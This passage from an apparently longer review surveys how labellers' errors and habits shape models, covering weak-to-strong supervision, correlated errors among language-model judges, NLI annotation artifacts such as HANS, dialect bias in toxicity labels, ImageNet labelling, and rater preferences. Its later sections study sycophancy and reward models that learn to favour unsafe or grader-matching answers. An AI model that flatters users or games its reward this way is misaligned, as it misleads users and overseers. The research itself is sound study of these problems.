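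supervisor: ‖e∥‖² + ‖e⊥‖²

student: A + ‖e∥‖²

where A is the error that the student would have with perfect labels. The student inherits all of e∥, however much data it has, and beats its supervisor only if ‖e⊥‖² is larger than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent their largest mistakes. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a student will gain from it.

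By this account, a more flexible student should copy more errors, which seems to contradict Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students copied fewer. But the equations describe a student with unlimited data, and Burns and colleagues trained their students briefly on limited data. Training time made a difference in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), which analysed a small neural network learning from a simpler one. With plentiful data, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training, but overtraining could then make it worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping among the usual explanations for a student's advantage, along with greater capacity and stronger limits on how closely the student can fit its labels.

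A teacher may also rely on a pattern that holds only for most examples. In photographs, cows often stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak teacher may confuse the animal with its background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analysed the effect of a difference in the share of unusual examples, such as cows in deserts, between the data that trained the teacher and the data it labels for the student. If the shares are equal, the student beats the teacher once it has enough labels. If they differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels. Experiments on image benchmarks supported the theory. Liu and colleagues improved the results by training the student a second time on only the examples where it was most confident, without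 knowing which examples were unusual.

Other work looks for better supervisors or better labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by how much they agree beyond what their accuracies would predict:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Independent models have a similarity score of 0. Across 12 pairs of models, students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, which of its labels are correct, and gives the student only the labels that seem trustworthy. Each student can then supervise a larger student, and the gains accumulated over several rounds.

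### Language models as labellers

Language models now do much of the labelling that people or hand-written rules used to do. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers by about 25 percentage points at a thirtieth of the cost. But models from different companies often err together, as the panels of model judges showed, and their overlapping training data can act like the shared keyword in the email example. *IFRS Compliance Verification* warns that standard label models assume independence even when the labellers are language models, and cites a 2026 result that correlated errors can reverse which label is most probable.

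*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, which usually offered more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities grew.

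These results mostly concern models that are no longer current, but later studies have found similar overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model gave the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often chose a different one.

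Models also make similar errors when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation was about the same without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The study cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That comparison is rough, because the human figures come from other research and some sets of events surprise everyone more than others.

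Shared errors also distort how models grade one another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark others and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was 41% accurate and the Llama model 51%. Developers can use such grades as rewards in training, which rewards the policy for repeating the grader's errors.

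Hossain and colleagues found that treating judges as independent can create false confidence when comparing two systems. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better until they accounted for the judges' shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted answers to estimate how judges' errors overlap and to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. *JABER* (2026) also accounts for shared bias when checking individual labels. As it collects more judgements on a label, it updates its estimates of how likely the label is to be correct and how likely the judges are to share a bias, so agreement alone is not enough to establish that the label is correct.

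## Crowd workers' habits in text and image datasets

People who build datasets tend to repeat themselves, and their habits, like labelling rules, can leave a pattern in the data even when every label is correct. Researchers call this pattern an annotation artifact if a model can use it to predict the label without the skill the dataset is meant to teach. The best-studied cases come from natural language inference, the task of judging the logical relation between two sentences.

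### How workers wrote hypotheses

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its makers showed crowd workers a photo caption, called the premise, and asked them to write three sentences, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). MultiNLI (MNLI) used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources.

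Someone who writes hundreds of these sentences will look for shortcuts that work for almost any caption. For example, one caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis said there were "at least three people" on the dock, the neutral one gave the woman a motive (providing for her family), and the contradiction said she was "not taking money".

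Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested how much these recipes reveal about the label. They trained a simple classifier, using only words and pairs of adjacent words, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI's test examples, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same guessing method. The words most closely tied to each label suggest how the workers wrote.

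| Label | Telltale words | Likely recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, least | Replace a detail with something more general |
| Neutral | tall, sad, favorite, first, because | Add a plausible detail or reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | Deny something, or name an incompatible activity |

A hurried worker can use "sleeping" to contradict nearly any activity in a photograph, and "cat" is probably useful because so many of the photographs show dogs. None of these words is very common, so the classifier must have drawn on many small clues. Length was also a clue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments.

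This habit doesn't make the labels wrong, since a sleeping woman isn't selling bamboo sticks. It affects which examples the dataset contains, so checking the labels one at a time would never reveal it.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test examples into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on its hard ones. On MultiNLI's first test set, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The gap is some evidence for this, but part of it could arise because examples without obvious clues are also harder to reason about.

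In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. On six of them, their classifier was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The largest gains were on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%) and MultiNLI (about 55% against 35%), the only two datasets for which workers had written the hypotheses. On three of the five datasets in which people only judged ready-made pairs, the classifier did no better than guessing the most common label.

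Some of the hypothesis-only model's successes had causes other than workers' habits. On a dataset converted automatically from older linguistic annotations, it scored 86.6%, higher than any published system that used both sentences. Many hypotheses in that dataset said that something was aware or sentient, and a model can guess from knowledge about the world that experts are sentient and a campaign isn't. In another converted dataset, automatic word replacement had produced ungrammatical sentences, mostly among the non-entailments, and the model seems to have learned to detect bad grammar.

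Some of the habits carry over between datasets. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019), a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI had an average AUC of 0.85 on SNLI itself (0.5 is chance). It scored 0.63 to 0.64 on MultiNLI and 0.63 on SICK, whose hypotheses people had judged but not written. On JOCI it did no better than chance, and a model trained on MultiNLI scored 0.46, so the clues it had learned were slightly misleading there.

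### Limits of the hypothesis-only test

A hypothesis-only classifier is a partial-input baseline, a model trained without some of the input that the task should require. High accuracy shows that the remaining input contains clues to the answer. Low accuracy is less informative, because a clue may be spread across the remaining and withheld input.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme example with six code words. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. They arranged the other combinations so that every code word appeared equally often with every label. A model given only one of the sentences can do no better than chance, but a model given both can get every answer right without understanding either.

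On SNLI, Feng and colleagues found that adding only the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had missed. In one of these, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying, and the added noun was "camera". Children who face a camera in SNLI's captions are usually smiling.

A model may not rely on a clue even when the clue is available. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) chose SNLI examples that a simple model could answer, mostly from the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis was that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. She was in a green field in the original premise and in the Sahara in the new one, which changed the label from contradiction to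 entailment. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have kept its old answer.

A full model based on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, usually changed its answer correctly. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six label changes, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Its average across all six was about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. The model did use the premise, but the clues in the hypothesis still appear to have lowered its accuracy.

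Models often beat chance on multiple-choice tests when they see only the answer options, but *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that their written reasoning often used strategies more sophisticated than spotting simple cues. *BenchMarker* (2026) also concludes that success without the question overstates how many shortcuts a test contains.

### Word overlap in model behaviour

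Researchers can more directly test what a model has learned by writing new examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Workers often wrote an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever all of a hypothesis's words appear in the premise.

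McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS around this shortcut and two narrower versions of it:

| Shortcut: assume the premise entails… | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| anything built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
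| any complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

They wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each template. Training on MultiNLI does little to penalize these shortcuts. Its training set has 2,419 examples in which every word of the hypothesis comes from the premise, and 2,158 of them (89%) are labelled entailment. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a learner could handle those by keeping the shortcut and adding a second one about negation.

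McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was then among the best. All four scored well on the ordinary test, but on HANS they nearly always answered "entailment". Their accuracy was almost perfect where that answer was correct and mostly below 10% where it was wrong, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT answered "entailment" every time the subject and object were swapped, as when a judge calls a lawyer in one sentence and the lawyer calls the judge in the other.

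People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but crowd workers don't seem to have relied on word overlap, since they scored about as well when the answer was entailment (75%) as when it was not (77%). Linguists scored 97%.

The shortcut came largely from the data. Other research had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training set, most of the models did very well, though they did not always generalise to kinds of sentence missing from the added examples.

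Models of the same type still behave this way when trained on MultiNLI. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that an ordinary BERT model scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 9.5% on the HANS examples where word overlap gives the wrong answer, although the HANS score varied widely between training runs. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned baseline models answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS examples, although that label is correct for only half of the dataset.

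### Large language models and the old clues

Most current language models answer inference questions by following an instruction, without special training on MultiNLI. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models on HANS and four other inference datasets. The models did poorly on nearly all five datasets without worked examples in the prompt, but much better with even one. The researchers also examined 40 of the largest Llama model's mistakes on MultiNLI, and all 40 involved sentence pairs that people could reasonably read in more than one way.

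Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed words that a reader should need and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested eight large language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-4o and Grok 4.7, and several smaller fine-tuned ones. Their measure is

share retained = (accuracy with words removed − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

With every noun removed, models that answered directly retained 36% to 72% of their performance on MultiNLI (0% means performing at chance). They retained 14% to 29% on ANLI, for which workers wrote hypotheses to fool a strong model, leaving less room for obvious clues. GPT-4o, for instance, retained 56% on MultiNLI and 26% on ANLI. The difference was much smaller for Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, which retained 43% and 38%, but the researchers ran it on only 400 examples from each task.

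One possible explanation is that the models had seen MultiNLI during pretraining and remembered it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked this in several ways and found no link between exposure and retained performance. They also had two other language models write new hypotheses for text published after September 1, 2026. For some hypotheses, these models followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples. For others, they followed instructions to avoid known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers checked the labels. When nouns were removed, all eight tested models retained more performance on the MultiNLI-style items than on those written to avoid clues. When the researchers instead removed the small grammatical words that carry many of the clues, including negations, the advantage reversed.

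Current models can therefore still use the clues. The experiment doesn't show that they rely on them when given the whole sentence, since removing the nouns leaves little other information. A person would probably also guess "contradiction" on seeing a hypothesis that begins with "nobody".

### Individual writers and shared instructions

An artifact may come from a few prolific writers or from something that influenced every writer. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) looked for individual writers' habits in MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A small group wrote each dataset. OpenBookQA had 84 writers, one of whom contributed 24% of the examples, and 380 people wrote the roughly 400,000 examples in the main part of MultiNLI.

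Their first experiment added an identifier for the writer to every example. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The increase on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, was not statistically significant. A model can often work out the writer without an identifier. When trained to recognise the five most productive writers in CommonsenseQA, BERT reached F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91, but its scores on MultiNLI were below 0.5.

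They then tested BERT on examples by writers whose work was not in its training data. For each dataset, they held out five small groups of writers, one group at a time, and compared the results with those from a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower for all five groups. On the other two datasets, it was lower for about half the groups.

Geva and colleagues tested whether some writers simply produce harder questions by moving 10% to 30% of a productive writer's examples into the training set, keeping the set's size constant. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in both question-answering datasets, so the questions hadn't been especially hard. Accuracy hardly changed on MultiNLI, where differences between writers seem mostly to reflect how hard their examples are.

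Geva and colleagues recommend that test sets come from different annotators than training sets. These annotator-disjoint splits prevent a model from scoring well by recognising an individual's style, but they don't protect against habits that annotators share. If nearly every worker uses "never" in contradictions, the word predicts the label just as well for workers whose examples weren't in the training set. MultiNLI showed little sign of individual bias in their study, yet more than half of its labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

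Annotators can pick up shared habits from their instructions. The SNLI guidelines illustrated the task with a scene of two dogs running through a field. The sample answers described the dogs as "animals outdoors", as running "to catch a stick", or as pets on a couch. Gururangan and colleagues noticed that workers' hypotheses often mentioned animals, outdoor scenes and reasons for acting.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets, mostly for question answering, for signs that workers copied the wording of the examples in their instructions. On average, the most common wording in a dataset's instructions appeared in 73% of the instruction examples and about 61% of the examples that workers wrote. In MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, every instruction example about the length of events used the phrase "how long", as did 88% of the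 workers' questions about length. Sometimes a wording was more common in the workers' examples than in the instructions. In Quoref, a reading test that requires working out whom a pronoun refers to, variants of "What is the name" made up 36% of the instruction examples and nearly 60% of the collected questions.

To test whether the wording was just the natural way to ask about the subject, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions from the MC-TACO and Quoref instructions, with or without the examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of questions when the students saw examples and 38% when they didn't. For "What is the name", the figures were 32% and 8%. The examples in the instructions evidently caused much of the pattern, though "how long" was common even without them.

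Models learned the wording to some degree. When Parmar and colleagues trained a smaller T5 language model only on questions with the common pattern, it averaged 52.6 across six datasets on test questions with the pattern and 44.0 on those without it. A larger T5 model scored 54.5 and 50. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap to about 5 points for the smaller model and 1.4 points for the larger one. The larger model seemed less sensitive to the pattern, but in BART, another family of models, size made little difference once training included all the questions.

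### Examples written by language models

Language models now write many of the examples that crowd workers used to write. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models nearly the same instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received and had the models write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained BERT classifiers on the hypotheses alone, without the premises.

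| Training hypotheses | Accuracy on SNLI | Accuracy on Llama 2's | Accuracy on Mistral's | Accuracy on GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (crowd workers) | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The models' hypotheses revealed far more about their labels than the workers' did. "Swimming in a pool" appeared in over 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, more than a fifth of them. The three models also shared habits with one another and with people. A classifier trained on the crowd workers' hypotheses predicted the labels of GPT-4's hypotheses more accurately than those of the workers' own.

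GPT-4's labels were nonetheless slightly more accurate. In a sample of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. A developer who compared the two datasets only on label accuracy would have chosen the one with stronger artifacts.

Some of the habits came directly from the prompt. Its sample neutral hypothesis contained "someone" and "catch", and both words became signs of a neutral hypothesis in Llama 2's data, much as SNLI's guidelines had influenced its workers. In a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a classifier using only ten chosen words was over 60% accurate on each of the models' datasets but only slightly more accurate than guessing on SNLI.

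These models date from 2023. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used newer ones, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, to write MultiNLI-style items, and the items still contained clues that other models could use. The same models left fewer clues when told what to avoid, so instructions can reduce known artifacts. For multiple-choice tests, *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that wrong answers written by different language models resembled one another but not those written by people. Using several models may therefore add less variety than using several people.

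### Dialect and toxicity labels

Annotators can also share habits when they judge existing text rather than write examples, as in the hypothetical dataset where they misread harmless comments in a dialect. Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, documented a real case in widely used collections of tweets. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, and found that tweets with higher estimates were more likely to have a label such as "offensive" or "abusive".

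Classifiers trained on these collections reproduced the association. One of them flagged almost half of the African American English tweets that annotators had considered inoffensive, a much higher rate than for tweets in white-aligned English. Its errors therefore added to the disparity already in the labels. On separate tweets by people who had stated their race, the classifiers were up to twice as likely to flag those by African Americans.

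Sap and colleagues then tested whether the habit depended on what annotators knew. They asked crowd workers to rate tweets in African American English. Some workers saw only the tweet, some were also told its likely dialect, and some were prompted to consider the likely race of its author. Workers in the last two groups were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive than those who saw only the tweet.

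The bias in the labels therefore came partly from how the datasets' makers presented the task. A word that is insulting between strangers can be friendly within a community, and workers who saw an isolated tweet could not easily tell which was meant. The experiment shows that adding more workers under the original conditions would mostly have reproduced the original judgements. It can't establish which tweets were truly offensive, because that depends on the audience.

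### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of each object on a long list, then showed the results to crowd workers and asked whether each picture contained that object. Workers were therefore confirming a suggested label rather than choosing the best one. The version most researchers use has 1,000 classes and gives every picture a single label, so a photograph of a desk might be labelled "desk", "monitor" or "keyboard" depending on which search had found it.

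*From ImageNet to Image Classification*, a 2020 study by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, found that more than a fifth of ImageNet's pictures contained objects from more than one class. People who saw a picture with a suggested label often accepted that label even when another fitted as well or better. Image classifiers were less accurate on pictures with several objects. But even when people thought the main object was not the one ImageNet had labelled, the classifiers picked ImageNet's label more often than chance would predict. They had evidently learned something about which object the collection process tended to favour.

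*Are we done with ImageNet?*, by Lucas Beyer and colleagues, collected new labels for the 50,000 ImageNet pictures that researchers use for testing. It used many models to list plausible labels for each picture. No person checked a picture if all the models agreed with its original label. Human annotators judged the suggested labels for the other 25,000 or so pictures and could accept several for each. Measured against the new labels, recent models had improved much less than their scores on the original labels suggested. The best models also agreed with the new labels slightly more often than the original labels did.

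Models trained on ImageNet can become more accurate than its labels, as the students of weaker supervisors did, because many of the label errors were scattered or hard to learn. But the models also learned some of the dataset's quirks. ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which people can't reliably tell apart, yet models predicted the original label for such pairs better than chance. The pictures for each class came from a different search, and the models had apparently learned differences between the search results rather than any difference between the objects.

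### Telling datasets apart

Habits in how a dataset is collected can leave patterns distinctive enough to identify it. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to predict which of 12 well-known image datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. The datasets differed in subject matter, so Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only pictures of cars from five datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Some datasets had more cars seen from the side, for instance, and others had more racing cars. Object detectors generally did worse on datasets they had not been trained on.

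Later datasets were much larger, and their makers hoped they would be more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He (2024) tried the experiment on three of them, YFCC, CC and DataComp, which each contain millions of pictures from the internet. A modern neural network identified the correct dataset for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty people averaged about 45% on the same task.

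The network stayed accurate after Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise or lowered the resolution, which suggests it did not rely on something trivial such as image quality. It had not just memorised its training pictures either, since its accuracy on new pictures rose as the training set grew. When they randomly divided a single dataset into artificial "datasets", the network learned nothing that helped it with new pictures, because there was no real difference to find.

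These experiments show that decisions about where to search and what to keep leave recognisable patterns in even very large collections. They provide little evidence about annotators, because nobody hired people to assign classes to the pictures in these three datasets. YFCC consists of what Flickr users uploaded, while the makers of CC and DataComp mostly used automatic filters to select pictures and captions from web pages. The network could tell the datasets apart without using any labels.

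A model can't use a mark that is on every picture in a dataset to predict the labels within that dataset. The mark becomes a shortcut when a developer combines collections with different mixes of labels, for example by taking most pictures of one class from one source. To isolate annotators' habits, researchers have to keep the examples fixed and change the annotators or what they know, as Sap and colleagues did with tweets.

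## What human feedback raters consistently prefer

Raters who compare model responses often choose answers that sound confident, agree with the user, or use headings and lists. A model trained on those choices may learn to produce more answers like these. Some of these preferences are reasonable, since a list can be easier to read than a long paragraph. Researchers look for such habits by searching existing preference data for features that predict raters' choices, or by testing a suspected habit directly.

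### Searching preference data for habits

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a search that doesn't depend on guessing in advance what raters like. It has three steps:

1. Find out how the responses differ. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. The researchers subtract one response's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the results. This small neural network learns to rebuild each difference from a few features, on average four out of a possible 32. A feature's sign shows which response has more of it.
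2. Describe each feature in words. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a description such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the model's answers correlate significantly with the feature's values.
3. Relate the features to raters' choices. For each feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

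P(A beats B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α, β and γ are fitted to the data. Including ℓ matters because raters often favour longer answers, and many other properties are correlated with length. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is the average difference between a response's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival and its chance when it has less.

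Movva and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on each dataset to see how much of the raters' behaviour these features explain. Across five datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for the reward models (0.5 is chance). On average they captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, ranging from 30% on HH-RLHF to 93% on LMArena. The list therefore omits much of what HH-RLHF's raters responded to, perhaps because the method uses only the responses and doesn't measure how well they suit the prompt.

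Some raters had written explanations for their choices, which the method did not use. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation mentioned at least one feature active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

### What raters chose in five datasets

The raters were very different groups. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a public website whose users vote on answers from different models. For HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic, crowd workers compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. PRISM's annotators discussed contentious topics with 21 models. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four answers from the same model. The Reddit data use upvotes instead of commissioned ratings, and a comment counts as preferred if it received at least twice as many upvotes as another reply. Movva and colleagues removed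 questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. The table lists some of the larger or more interesting effects, in percentage points of win rate.

| Dataset | Raised the win rate | Lowered the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31); cautious, noncommittal framing (−21) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14); advice instead of clarifying questions (+7) | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer (−14); helping with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
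| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement (+44) | Declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14); definitive opinions instead of neutrality (−8) |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48); emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
| Reddit | A definitive answer (+8); informal language (+7) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |

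Annotators in most datasets preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but most preferences were specific to one dataset. To compare the datasets more fairly, Movva and colleagues had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each for the same properties. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's users strongly favoured an informal tone, whereas PRISM's annotators disliked it more than any other property in the comparison. Responses that took a critical stance and stressed harms did well on Reddit but badly in Community Alignment. Developers often train on several preference datasets at once, so one part of the training data can reward a property that another part penalises.

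Even a strong average preference may not be shared by every annotator. In Community Alignment, the choice between lists and prose had the largest effect. Annotators preferred lists on average, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred prose.

### Reversing 1,000 votes

LMArena users' dislike of refusals has consequences for safety. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and the loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained reward models on the altered data. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, the reward models' accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2% after 1,000 swaps. Scores for other skills, including maths and following instructions, did not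 change significantly.

A score so far below chance means the original reward model had learned to favour unsafe answers. Since the researchers changed only the labels of those pairs, the experiment also shows that the votes caused much of the problem. The voters didn't necessarily make a mistake, though, because someone who asks for an explicit story has reason to prefer one to a refusal. Reversing that vote replaces the user's standard with the developer's.

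The same swaps changed the model rankings based on LMArena's votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the site's rating scale and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

For the other features, Movva and colleagues have only correlations, and a property can predict raters' choices without influencing them. In Community Alignment, for example, annotators tended to reject answers that mentioned sustainability, probably because those answers strayed from the question. Someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event got advice about renting or buying second-hand, and someone who wanted help building a website got advice about renewable-powered hosting. Hostility to environmentalism seems less likely to be the reason, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to mark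 down any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant, because it learns whatever predicts the choice.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues examined whether raters encourage this. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 properties, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how each property affected raters' choices with the others held constant. Their statistical model correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

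No single property changed the chance that raters preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest. Raters also favoured truthful responses, so their choices rewarded both agreement and accuracy, which conflict when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers chose between a response that agreed with it and one that corrected it and explained why. The agreeing responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The workers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. Because the workers did not hold the misconceptions,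 the experiment measures how well people resist a convincing falsehood, not how much they enjoy being told they are right.

Agreement is often the right response, but Sharma and colleagues' analysis of HH-RLHF did not separate correct beliefs from incorrect ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) made that distinction in nearly 42,000 examples from three datasets. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, raters chose the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

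| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. When they differed, raters picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement with valid factual claims more than agreement with invalid moral ones, as they should if they are judging well. Chatbot Arena's users did the reverse, and strongly favoured responses that endorsed unjustified moral or interpersonal claims.

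Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that raters generally reward flattery. But they add that if a dataset is full of valid claims, raters could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself earns reward.

### Confidence and factual errors

Raters can also mistake a confident tone for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in the responses. The researchers carefully checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

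| Hidden instruction | Responses with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

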